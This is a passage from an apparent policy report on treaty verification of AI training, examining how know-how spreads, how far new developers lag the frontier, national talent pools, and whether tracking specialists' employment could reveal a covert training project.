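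Hugging Face thinks pretraining a model like Llama 3 today would probably take only two or three people, given enough computing power. Meta credited 559 people with the original. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because Meta's list covers much more than pretraining and Hugging Face's staff had already trained several models. Dozens of people worked for a year on BLOOM, an earlier attempt to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3, and they had to create the software and the dataset as well as train the model. A new team can now download the software and the data. This makes people-based verification harder, because a covert project can use public work where it would once have needed its own staff, who could have revealed it.

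AI agents have begun to reproduce parts of the process too. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents six AI development tasks without internet access and compared their results with software and recipes made by people. In the pretraining task, an agent had 12 hours and four GPUs to design and train a language model. The human standard was Ai2's published OLMo 2 recipe, run on the same hardware. The OLMo 2 recipe reached a perplexity of 14.17 (lower means better prediction of unseen text), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 12.77 for about $45 in model usage. Opus 5.5 also beat the human standard on four other tasks and almost equalled it on the last, training a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The other ten agents averaged 0.60 on an index where the human standard is 1.

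The scale was small. The OLMo 2 comparison run used about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The cap in the Scher draft is more than three thousand times higher, and Ai2 designed the recipe for far longer runs. An agent working for twelve hours on four GPUs also encounters few of the faults that appear when hundreds of machines run for a month. Within those limits, the agents are dependable. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train a model. The agents took the work from data preparation to a finished model, and on average their models beat the starting ones on all seven tests. The researchers found little left to improve in execution and concluded that it was not the main limit.

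Other researchers now use published papers to train AI agents to post-train language models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes software that has so far turned recent papers about datasets into 281 practical exercises.

### What the documents leave out

A technical report usually describes only the recipe that worked. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, a member of the SmolLM3 team, argues that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The SmolLM3 records give some idea of how much is missing. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours. Before and during it, Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations (smaller experiments that change one thing at a time), which took another 115,200 GPU-hours. Debugging and a restart added 46,080. Together, the experiments and repairs used 58 per cent as much computing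 as the main run. They probably took a larger share of the staff's attention than of the computing, since most of the final month was uneventful.

Training slowed sharply within hours of launch. The team first blamed the storage system, which was removing data that the run still needed. Moving the data did not help, so the engineers tried a single machine, saw the same slowdown and realised the fault was in the software. The program that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short experiments had never exposed the problem. The replacement program made the training curve noisier. Someone remembered a similar bug from several years earlier, in which the software had not shuffled the text properly, and this was the cause again.

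The engineers found a more serious fault after a trillion tokens of training. The training curve looked healthy, but SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. They suspected the code that split the model between GPUs, because it was one of the few parts they had not tested separately. They found that it gave every part of the split model the same random starting values. The fix took only a few lines of code, but Hugging Face discarded the trillion tokens of training and started again.

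Two parts of this episode are hard to learn from a report. One is the memory of the old shuffling bug, which is the kind of tacit knowledge experienced staff bring. The other is the decision to restart, which depended on comparing results with an earlier model's and judging that the damage was too great to repair later. Published checkpoints can supply the comparison but help less with the judgement, as Marin found when it trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The loss, a measure of prediction error, kept jumping for roughly the first 70,000 steps. When Marin asked the wider community for advice, some people predicted disaster and others called the jumps acceptable. Marin tried several standard remedies, but its log records that none made much difference. The run eventually went through restarts and changes to the architecture, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin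 32B* (2025).

Marin could at least ask for help in public. A covert team with the same problem would have to solve it with its own people or ask outsiders, who might wonder why the team wanted to know.

Hardware also causes problems. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) shows a training curve with no sudden jumps over 17 trillion tokens, and Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports a 33-day pretraining run. But a talk announced by AI Council describes engineers having to recover from faults in brand-new GPUs. Partway through the run, the mechanism that distributes work among the model's specialised parts began to collapse, and the engineers made six changes at once. Hugging Face recommends testing each change separately, but they evidently could not wait to do that. Arcee also had an outside firm prepare its data, so the company's staff list would not include everyone whose skill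 the model depended on.

Reports can also leave out much of the computing. Ai2 repeated each post-training stage of Olmo 3 with different settings, and it lost at least a day of the roughly five-day final reinforcement-learning run to instability. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Ai2 also spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating artificial training data, around five times the hours it spent on pretraining. The chips were different, so the hours are not directly comparable, but a budget based on pretraining alone would be far too low.

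Public logs gradually let others look up this kind of experience. Marin records its failed experiments along with the successful ones, and readers of the SmolLM3 account now know to check the random starting values. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that Marin predicted the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run before launching it, and that the run did slightly better than predicted. A team that can forecast a result this well has less need for an expert's instinct about whether a run is going wrong.

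That run was still only a tenth of the cap in the Scher draft, and SmolLM3 used only 384 GPUs. None of these logs covers a cluster as large as those leading companies use. Scher warns that small experiments can mislead, so a public result at modest scale may not hold at the frontier.

### Leading companies publish less than they did

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the best-known measure of openness, gave major developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found them most secretive about training data and computing. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index, which added criteria and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes the new criteria but also reports large falls at individual companies, such as Meta's from 60 to 31.

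Islam and Zaman avoided this difficulty by applying the same 24 requirements to every model. They compared each release with the previous one in the same family and found that documentation got worse in 11 cases, improved in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion from each, but its later reports give only broader categories. The audit excludes post-training, so DeepSeek gets no credit for explaining how it trained R1 to reason. The results still suggest that even companies known for openness now say less about pretraining.

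Developers of the strongest closed models disclose even less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the data mixture, number of parameters or training time for several of their largest systems, according to a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index by Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

Full releases keep adding to what outsiders know about models trained with up to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, so more people could reproduce those models. But knowledge of how to match the newest models is increasingly confined to the technical staff of the leading companies, which makes a list of those staff more useful to a verifier.

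Growing secrecy also weakens one of the clues that employment tracking depends on. When most leading researchers published, a specialist who stopped publishing stood out. Now that companies withhold so much of their research, a specialist who stops publishing may have taken an ordinary job at one of them.

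## Small and new teams that came close to the frontier

Several companies less than four years old have released models only a few months behind the best in the world. How they learned to do this matters for verification. If know-how spreads mainly through documents (papers, code and downloadable models), teams that include nobody from a leading laboratory should succeed about as often as teams that do. If it spreads mainly through people, teams that hire from leading laboratories should succeed more often, and verifiers could identify a serious new project by tracking where specialists work.

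### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a lag is to convert a difference in test scores into a difference in time. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first public release of a closed model with an equal or higher score and the day the open model could be downloaded. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 had reached that level.

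A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December it was 93 days for Kimi and 177 for Ergo. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could use the model through Moonshot's paid service from 23 October, which would make the lag at launch only 52 days. Raschka points out that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and that would lengthen the lag.

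The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. For example, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a general index and gets a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three months before GPT-5.4. That would make the lag about six months.

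*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a collection of such estimates from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

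Followers also look better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private data. Amazon (2026) published scores that fit this pattern. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's own unpublished test, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus scored 85.3. Amazon designed that test and was launching a competitor to Kimi, so it is not a neutral source, but the reversal suggests that developers prepare for the public tests.

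The scores themselves are also uncertain. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, a mark GPT-5 had passed the previous August, so the lag was nearly six months. But the confidence interval for K2.5 runs from 145.1 to 154.6. At the low end, the lag would be more than nine months, and at the high end, K2.5 would have beaten GPT-5.2, which was then six weeks old. Errors in different models' scores are probably somewhat correlated, so the true uncertainty should be smaller than this. Still, a difference of a month or two between developers means very little.

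Most of the 2026 estimates fall between two and seven months, and Epoch AI puts the average since January at four. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert gives a more pessimistic range of 6 to 18 months, which he thinks has held throughout the history of open models.

### Seven developers compared

The table covers seven developers that are new, small or outside the established leaders. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the named model, and a dash means there is no figure to compare.

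| Developer | Started | Staff | Where senior people learned the work | Training compute (FLOP) | Distance from the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 199 on the V3 list | Chinese universities and a hedge fund | 4 × 10²⁴ (R1) | 130 days (R1) |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | 168 on the Kimi K2 list | Founder did student research with Google and Meta | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (K3.1 Pro) |
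| Z.ai | 2019 | — | Tsinghua University | 4.4 × 10²⁴ (GLM-4.7) | 3.4 to about 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| xAI | 2023 | No contributor list | Google, DeepMind and OpenAI | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | About level (Grok 4) |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | 18 authors on its first model | Meta and DeepMind | — | About level with the previous closed generation (Mistral Large 4) |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | About 320 employees | DeepMind | — | Behind the previous closed generation (Beam) |
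| Amazon's Ergo team | New head in late 2025 | — | Robotics company Covariant | — | 175 days (Ergo) |

The distances for Mistral and Reflection come from the comparison Amazon published in December 2026, so they don't show how close the models were to the frontier at release. Mistral Large 4 beat Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation, on six of twelve tests, and Beam beat Opus 4.8 on one.

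### Teams with and without veterans

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that expertise can spread through documents without people moving between laboratories. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in 2023 and hired largely young graduates of Chinese universities. DeepSeek had no known core of people from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, yet it released R1 only 130 days after a comparable closed model. OpenAI had published little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several laboratories nevertheless followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. It estimates that o1 used about ten times as much compute as R1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. The most useful thing these laboratories learned from OpenAI may have been that the method could work.

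DeepSeek's staff learned by practice as well as by reading. By the time of R1 they had trained several large models of their own and invented methods, including the GRPO algorithm, that others copied. They had gained tacit knowledge without first working beside people who already had it. A government with a couple of years and enough chips could presumably do the same, and none of its researchers would appear on a list of former OpenAI and Google staff. But it would need several large training runs, and each would give more people a chance to notice the project.

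Newer Chinese teams seem to have learned even faster. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's assessment that some laboratories with top-scoring models had started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success. Lambert also thought that many Chinese companies needed only about six months to come near the best open-weight models. That is very little time for beginners to become experts, although the best open-weight models were still some way behind the closed ones.

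Some of these teams may have hired their experts from DeepSeek. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek-V2, later moved to the phone maker Xiaomi to lead work on its MiMo models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranks MiMo V2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 as tied for the best open-weight model of April 2026, ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A verifier who tracked only people from American laboratories would have missed Luo's move, but tracking DeepSeek's staff as well could have revealed it.

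Mistral's early history fits the view that know-how spreads through people. Three researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded the company in April 2023 and released a model with 7 billion parameters that September. They could hardly have taught a team of novices to build such a model in five months. Mistral released its next model, Mixtral, that December, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, credits it with starting to move open-weight models towards GPT-4's level.

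xAI also started with experienced people, and it went further. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, two years after the company's launch, and scored 147.4 on the index from Epoch AI, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, then three months old. But it was also by far the most expensive model in the table. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, which scored higher a month later. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. If so, xAI had enough chips to afford mistakes that would have sunk a poorer team.

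Meta is neither small nor new, but it is a useful comparison because it already had plenty of chips and access to every public document before it recruited new researchers. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models. Meta then hired heavily from its rivals, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the Epoch AI index. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that level two months earlier. Meta was also buying many more chips at the time, so the result can't be attributed to the new staff alone.

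Reflection AI shows that having veterans of a leading lab does not guarantee a competitive model. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, were both staff research scientists at DeepMind, according to FutureSearch. The company now has more employees than either DeepSeek or Moonshot credited on the models in the table, but Beam trails both Chinese companies' recent work. This may be because Reflection is the youngest of the seven companies.

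Amazon's experience is harder to interpret. In December 2024, Amazon set up a laboratory in San Francisco around several dozen people from the start-up Adept, and GeekWire reports that the lab grew to about 80 people at its peak. Its head was David Luan, who guessed that fewer than 150 people could lead a frontier training run. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* says he had led work on large language models at Google. GeekWire found from LinkedIn profiles that four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon were gone by the time Luan left in February 2026. Amazon later closed the site.

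Ergo came from a separate Amazon research team led by Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor whose own start-up, Covariant, built AI for robots. Abbeel had worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, before it trained large language models. Luan's team worked on agents that operate software, while Abbeel's, as Amazon describes it, builds the base model, so Ergo's release doesn't show that outsiders did better than veterans at the same job. The announcement of Ergo also doesn't list who worked on it, and some of Adept's former staff may have helped.

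Moonshot falls somewhere in between. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research with Google and Meta, but at that time neither company was training models at close to today's scale. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to good execution in known areas, such as data, architecture and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had. Most of that sounds like work a capable team can learn by doing.

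Hiring veterans seems to save time but not to be strictly necessary. DeepSeek, Z.ai and probably Moonshot came within about six months of the frontier without a large group of people from the leading American laboratories. xAI and Meta came closer, but they had both large budgets and experienced staff, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of the two. Employment tracking therefore looks most useful against a project that needs to match the newest closed models quickly, and much weaker against a government that would accept a model half a year old. Such a model could still be a serious violation, because every compute estimate in the table exceeds the Scher draft's cap.

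### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation complicates this comparison because it lets a developer learn from a rival without reading its papers or hiring its staff. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

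How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. Another piece of evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the full model only about 56 per cent of the time. From such evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a severalfold shortage of compute but probably not a tenfold one. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

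A distilled model also matches the original more closely on some tasks than on others. The distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on a standard mathematics test, close to the original's 97.3, but only 62.1 on difficult science questions, where the original scored 71.5. An index that gives mathematics a lot of weight will therefore make a distilled model look closer to the frontier than it is. A team that trains on another model's answers generally still needs large-scale reinforcement learning, and staff who can run it, to build a strong reasoning model.

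This weakens the case for documents, since part of what DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to have learned from published work may have come from other companies' models. But it doesn't help employment tracking, because nobody changes jobs when a developer copies a model's answers. The provider of a closed model can look for customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, and a treaty could require it to do so. That protection disappears when the stronger model is open.

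Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests how much a team could do from such a starting point. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), it is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, the 3-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July. Moonshot therefore went from 95 days behind to 64 without pretraining a new model. Anyone with enough hardware could have started from the same K3 weights, but without Moonshot's post-training data or its experience with the model.

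### Support, money and failed attempts

The table understates the staff and compute involved, because the contributor lists omit some supporting staff and the compute figures omit the experiments that come before training. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. They could have avoided most of that expense if they had been able to learn everything they needed by copying published work.

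Several of the teams also had rich parent companies. High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips before it created DeepSeek, and Amazon designs its own chips and runs some of the world's largest data centres. A team inside such a company doesn't have to build a computing facility or recruit people to run it, so the size of its research staff can understate how many people the whole project needed. This slightly helps people-based verification, because a covert project would have more witnesses than its research staff alone. But a government could also borrow staff and machines from an existing data centre, where the extra activity would be less noticeable than a new building.

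Failures are the hardest thing to correct for, because few companies write a technical report about a model that didn't work. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracks, only 23 beat every earlier open model. Many of the others were small or specialised and never meant to set a record, so that 7 per cent isn't a success rate. Even so, DeepSeek and Moonshot are the successes from a much larger field, and nobody knows how many teams without experienced leaders tried to do the same and gave up. If there were many, know-how passes through documents less reliably than the successes suggest.

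The failures that do become public tend to involve large companies. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* describes how Amazon spent heavily on AI while its own models made little impression. Amazon has since produced Ergo, so even this case may have been a delay rather than a failure.

### Catching up and getting ahead

All these lags are for teams that were following earlier work, and teams can follow quickly outside language models too. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

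Followers have found it much harder to get ahead. SemiAnalysis judged that DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. But OpenAI had by then moved on to reasoning models. Epoch AI argues that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't overtake them by copying, because the leaders keep improving while it trains. The leaders can also copy the smaller laboratory's best ideas, especially if it publishes them.

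If a treaty halted frontier AI development, a covert project could take as long as it needed to catch up. Starting from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, it would be only about three months behind. The record of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that a competent team could close most of that gap even if few of its members had worked at the leading labs.

A project trying to surpass the last public model would have no one to copy. A covert project would also lack public users, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead in at least one area by training continuously on user feedback. None of the seven developers has yet shown that a team without veterans can take a clear lead, so a government seeking one would have more reason to recruit from the leading laboratories, where a verifier would be watching.

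## Whether one country could staff a covert project from its own people

Other governments can often see when a state hires AI specialists from abroad. The recruits need visas and leave employers in other countries, and people who turn down an offer can tell others about it. A government with enough specialists at home would leave none of this evidence. To judge which states have enough, an observer needs to know where researchers studied, where they work now and whether they have helped train a large model.

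### Where researchers study and work

Most national comparisons rely on NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, treats people with papers accepted there as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, and uses the country of their first degree as a proxy for their origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers the 2022 conference, which accepted 2,671 papers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the results for an earlier sample of 675 researchers from 2019. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* applies the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. In the table, a dash means there is no comparable figure.

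| Conference year | First degree in China (%) | First degree in the US (%) | Working in the US (%) | Working in China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29 | 20 | 59 | 11 |
| 2022 | 47 | — | 42 | 28 |
| 2025 | 51 | 12 | — | — |

China now educates about half of these researchers, and more of them work there than before. At one global AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong together contributed more than half of the papers and the United States about 32 per cent, according to The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026). Researchers everywhere have also become less mobile, with MacroPolo finding that 42 per cent worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55 per cent three years earlier.

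These figures measure publishing, and the leading American companies now publish little about their best models. The later figures therefore probably understate the American share of people who can do frontier work.

The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, compares countries by the degrees they award. The council judged 154 of 2,320 academic fields relevant to AI software or hardware, but other countries don't publish such detailed data, so it had to compare all science and engineering degrees. China awarded 65 per cent more doctorates in these subjects than the United States in 2018 and 99 per cent more in 2022. The comparison is loose, since about a third of the American graduates counted had studied something with no relevance to AI. American universities still trained 90 per cent more of the top AI researchers with doctorates than Chinese universities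 did. Degrees are a better guide to how many people a country could train over a decade than to how many it could assign to a secret project next year.

Other counts of AI talent seem to contradict one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an estimate from the research-data company Digital Science that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. interface's *Talent in talent out*, using data on 616 million workers, finds that the United States and India have by far the most AI professionals. The three are probably counting different people. An engineer in Bangalore who adapts existing models for a bank may count as an AI professional without being a researcher, and few people in any of these totals have worked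 on a frontier training run.

### The international workforce in the United States

The United States has the most people with frontier experience, but many of them came from abroad. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, non-citizens earned 59 per cent of the country's AI-relevant doctorates in 2022. The Economist found that roughly 35 per cent of the 2025 authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China.

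Most Chinese-educated AI researchers working in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. An American project could therefore hire many foreign-born experts without anyone crossing a border.

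Security clearance would be harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that a secret American project might be unable to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people it wanted, because nearly half of top researchers come from China. That figure is global, so the 35 per cent for American institutions is the better guide. If 5,000 people in the United States had useful experience and the project excluded everyone with a Chinese first degree, it would still have about 3,250 candidates. The project might lose some of the best people, but it would not run short. The checks could also attract attention, since they can take months or years and investigators may interview an applicant's friends and relatives.

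### DeepSeek's authors

China is the best test of whether a state can build a near-frontier team without foreign recruits, because DeepSeek credited its staff by name. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. It found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a research catalogue that records the institutions named on academic papers. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for only one year.

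In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 people, and the result hardly changed. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had been only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China.

Foreign experience seems to be more common among the most important researchers. Of the 31 who worked on all seven papers, only ten have purely Chinese records. Some of the other 21 may have no affiliation on file, but the 80 people with American ties are also the most cited in the pool. A country that had never sent students abroad might have found it harder to build DeepSeek. But the researchers with foreign experience went abroad as students or academics, and most came home. An observer watching for foreign hires while the company was growing would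 have seen very few.

The data have errors that probably exaggerate the foreign ties. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. These listings probably arose because the OpenAlex catalogue sometimes merges two researchers with the same name, which happens easily with common Chinese names written in Latin letters. The data also miss some foreign ties, because a student who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there would have no American record. Neither kind of error changes the finding that DeepSeek recruited overwhelmingly in China, since 197 of the 201 people had a past or present Chinese affiliation. The errors would matter more to a verifier who built a watch list from OpenAlex, because the list would include some of the wrong people.

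### What national model projects show

A country may have strong researchers but no one who can run a large training effort, so models trained there are better evidence of that ability. The table sorts eleven countries by what developers there have done. "Near the frontier" means within roughly one generation of the best closed models.

| Country | Experience at home | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
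| United States | At the frontier | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| China | Near the frontier | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai |
| United Kingdom | At the frontier, for an American owner | Google DeepMind's London staff |
| France | Near the frontier | Mistral Large 4 |
| South Korea | Large models below the frontier | LG's K-EXAONE and rival national models |
| Canada | Large models below the frontier | Cohere's Command A |
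| Israel | Large models below the frontier | AI21 Labs' Jamba |
| Japan | Large models below the frontier | The public LLM-jp project |
| India | Large models below the frontier | Sarvam AI's 105-billion-parameter model |
| Russia | Large models below the frontier | Sber's GigaChat |
| United Arab Emirates | Large models, but dependent on foreign staff | Falcon and K2 Think |

Britain has a small share of the world's AI researchers, as City AM notes, but it is much stronger in frontier experience. DeepMind's London staff help to build Gemini, and some could lead a training run elsewhere. However, they work for an American company, and many are not British. If the British government moved a group of them to a secret project, Google would know at once that they had gone, and the US government quite possibly would too.

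France owes its place to Mistral, whose founders had worked for Meta and DeepMind in Paris. Having so much of its expertise in one company is a weakness. Canada and Israel have a similar problem at a lower level. Both have excellent researchers, but many work for the local offices of American companies, and each country has only one well-known developer of large language models.

South Korea has tested its domestic skill more directly than any other country in the middle group. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to compete to build national models from scratch, and in January 2026 it eliminated two. One was led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Naver probably had the skill to train its own component and chose to save time. Still, a model labeled as national may contain work that its developer downloaded, so the label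 is weak evidence of national skill.

A country doesn't need people with frontier experience to break the cap in the Scher draft. South Korea and Japan already have people who have publicly carried out training runs above it. K-EXAONE, from South Korea's LG, has about 23 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Japan's LLM-jp project trained a 172-billion-parameter model on 2.1 trillion tokens (about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

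India has the greatest potential to grow. Nearly all top Indian researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 about a fifth had stayed in India, according to MacroPolo. Sarvam's model came out of a government programme to build models in India. An ambitious project would probably still want to bring experienced Indians back from American laboratories, and those returns would be about as visible as foreign hiring. Russia, by contrast, lost many technical specialists after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Those who remain have had fewer dealings with Western companies since then, so foreign observers have fewer former colleagues to ask about them.

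The United Arab Emirates relies most on foreigners. Its Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as DeepSeek-R1. AI World lists Abu Dhabi's AI university among the institutions outside China and the United States that stood out at NeurIPS in 2025. The university recruited most of its faculty abroad, and its K2 Think model of 2025 built on Alibaba's Qwen. The country has money, chips and specialists, but many of the specialists have foreign passports, former colleagues in several countries and the option of leaving, which makes conditions close to ideal for a verifier.

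Other countries may become less dependent on foreign-trained experts. The study by interface finds that the share of locally trained AI professionals rose in Germany, Finland and Switzerland in the past year. Switzerland has also trained the Apertus models at home.

### A project that needs 150 people

Suppose a covert project to match the best open-weight models needs 150 people with experience of large training runs. The number is realistic, since DeepSeek's V3 paper credits 148 people with research and engineering. The other contributors mostly labelled data or handled business and compliance.

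Nobody has counted the experienced people in each country, so the pools below are assumptions. The figure of 5,000 people for the United States is in line with company lists and headcounts. For China, the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi lists name 544 people. If three-quarters of them did technical work, the same share as on the V3 paper, those companies had about 400 researchers and engineers. The table assumes 2,000 for the whole country because many other Chinese companies also train large models. The pool of 300 represents a country with one or two serious developers, such as France or South Korea. The last column multiplies each pool by the rates at which Google and Meta lost AI staff to rivals in 2024.

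| Assumed national pool | 150 people as a share of it (%) | Ordinary moves to rivals in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (United States) | 3 | 215 to 270 |
| 2,000 (China) | 7.5 | 86 to 108 |
| 300 (one or two developers) | 50 | 13 to 16 |

In the smallest pool, the departures would be hard to miss, because half of the country's experts would leave their jobs in a year when about 15 normally move. The main developer would probably stop releasing models, and its investors and customers would ask why. The government could recruit abroad to spare its own companies, but that would leave the kind of evidence it hoped to avoid.

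In the American pool, 150 departures would be well within the ordinary movement between companies, but they might be noticed because the people never reappeared anywhere else. Sheehan and Zhuang, two analysts at a think tank, found current employers for all 100 of their researchers after six years. If a verifier could do as well with the whole pool, 150 experts with no known employer would stand out even among 5,000. But 40 of the 87 who stayed in America are professors, whose jobs are public, while an engineer who keeps a cluster running may have no publications and an out-of-date online profile.

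Chinese records are harder to use. Johnston and Zegart could not identify an affiliation for 85 of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's papers, or 24 per cent, even though the company is famous. If the same share held across a pool of 2,000, about 480 people would be missing from the catalogue for innocent reasons, more than three times the 150 the project needs. An intelligence service would have better sources than OpenAlex, but an observer who relied on public records alone could easily miss those 150.

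Senior people are easier to follow. The OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent as chief AI scientist made the news, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* mentions it along with Yang's return. The 31 people credited on all seven DeepSeek papers would also be few enough to track. If most of them were missing from the next paper, an observer would have good reason to ask where they had gone, though the absence of one or two would mean little.

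All of this assumes that the staff change employers. If a government assigned secret work to an existing company and its people kept their jobs, employment records would look normal, and an observer would have to rely on interviews, auditors or informants. The example also depends heavily on the project needing 150 experienced people. A project that only wanted to reproduce an older model might need 15. That is no more than the number who move in an ordinary year in a pool of 300, so far more countries could staff such a project unnoticed.

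### Chinese travel restrictions

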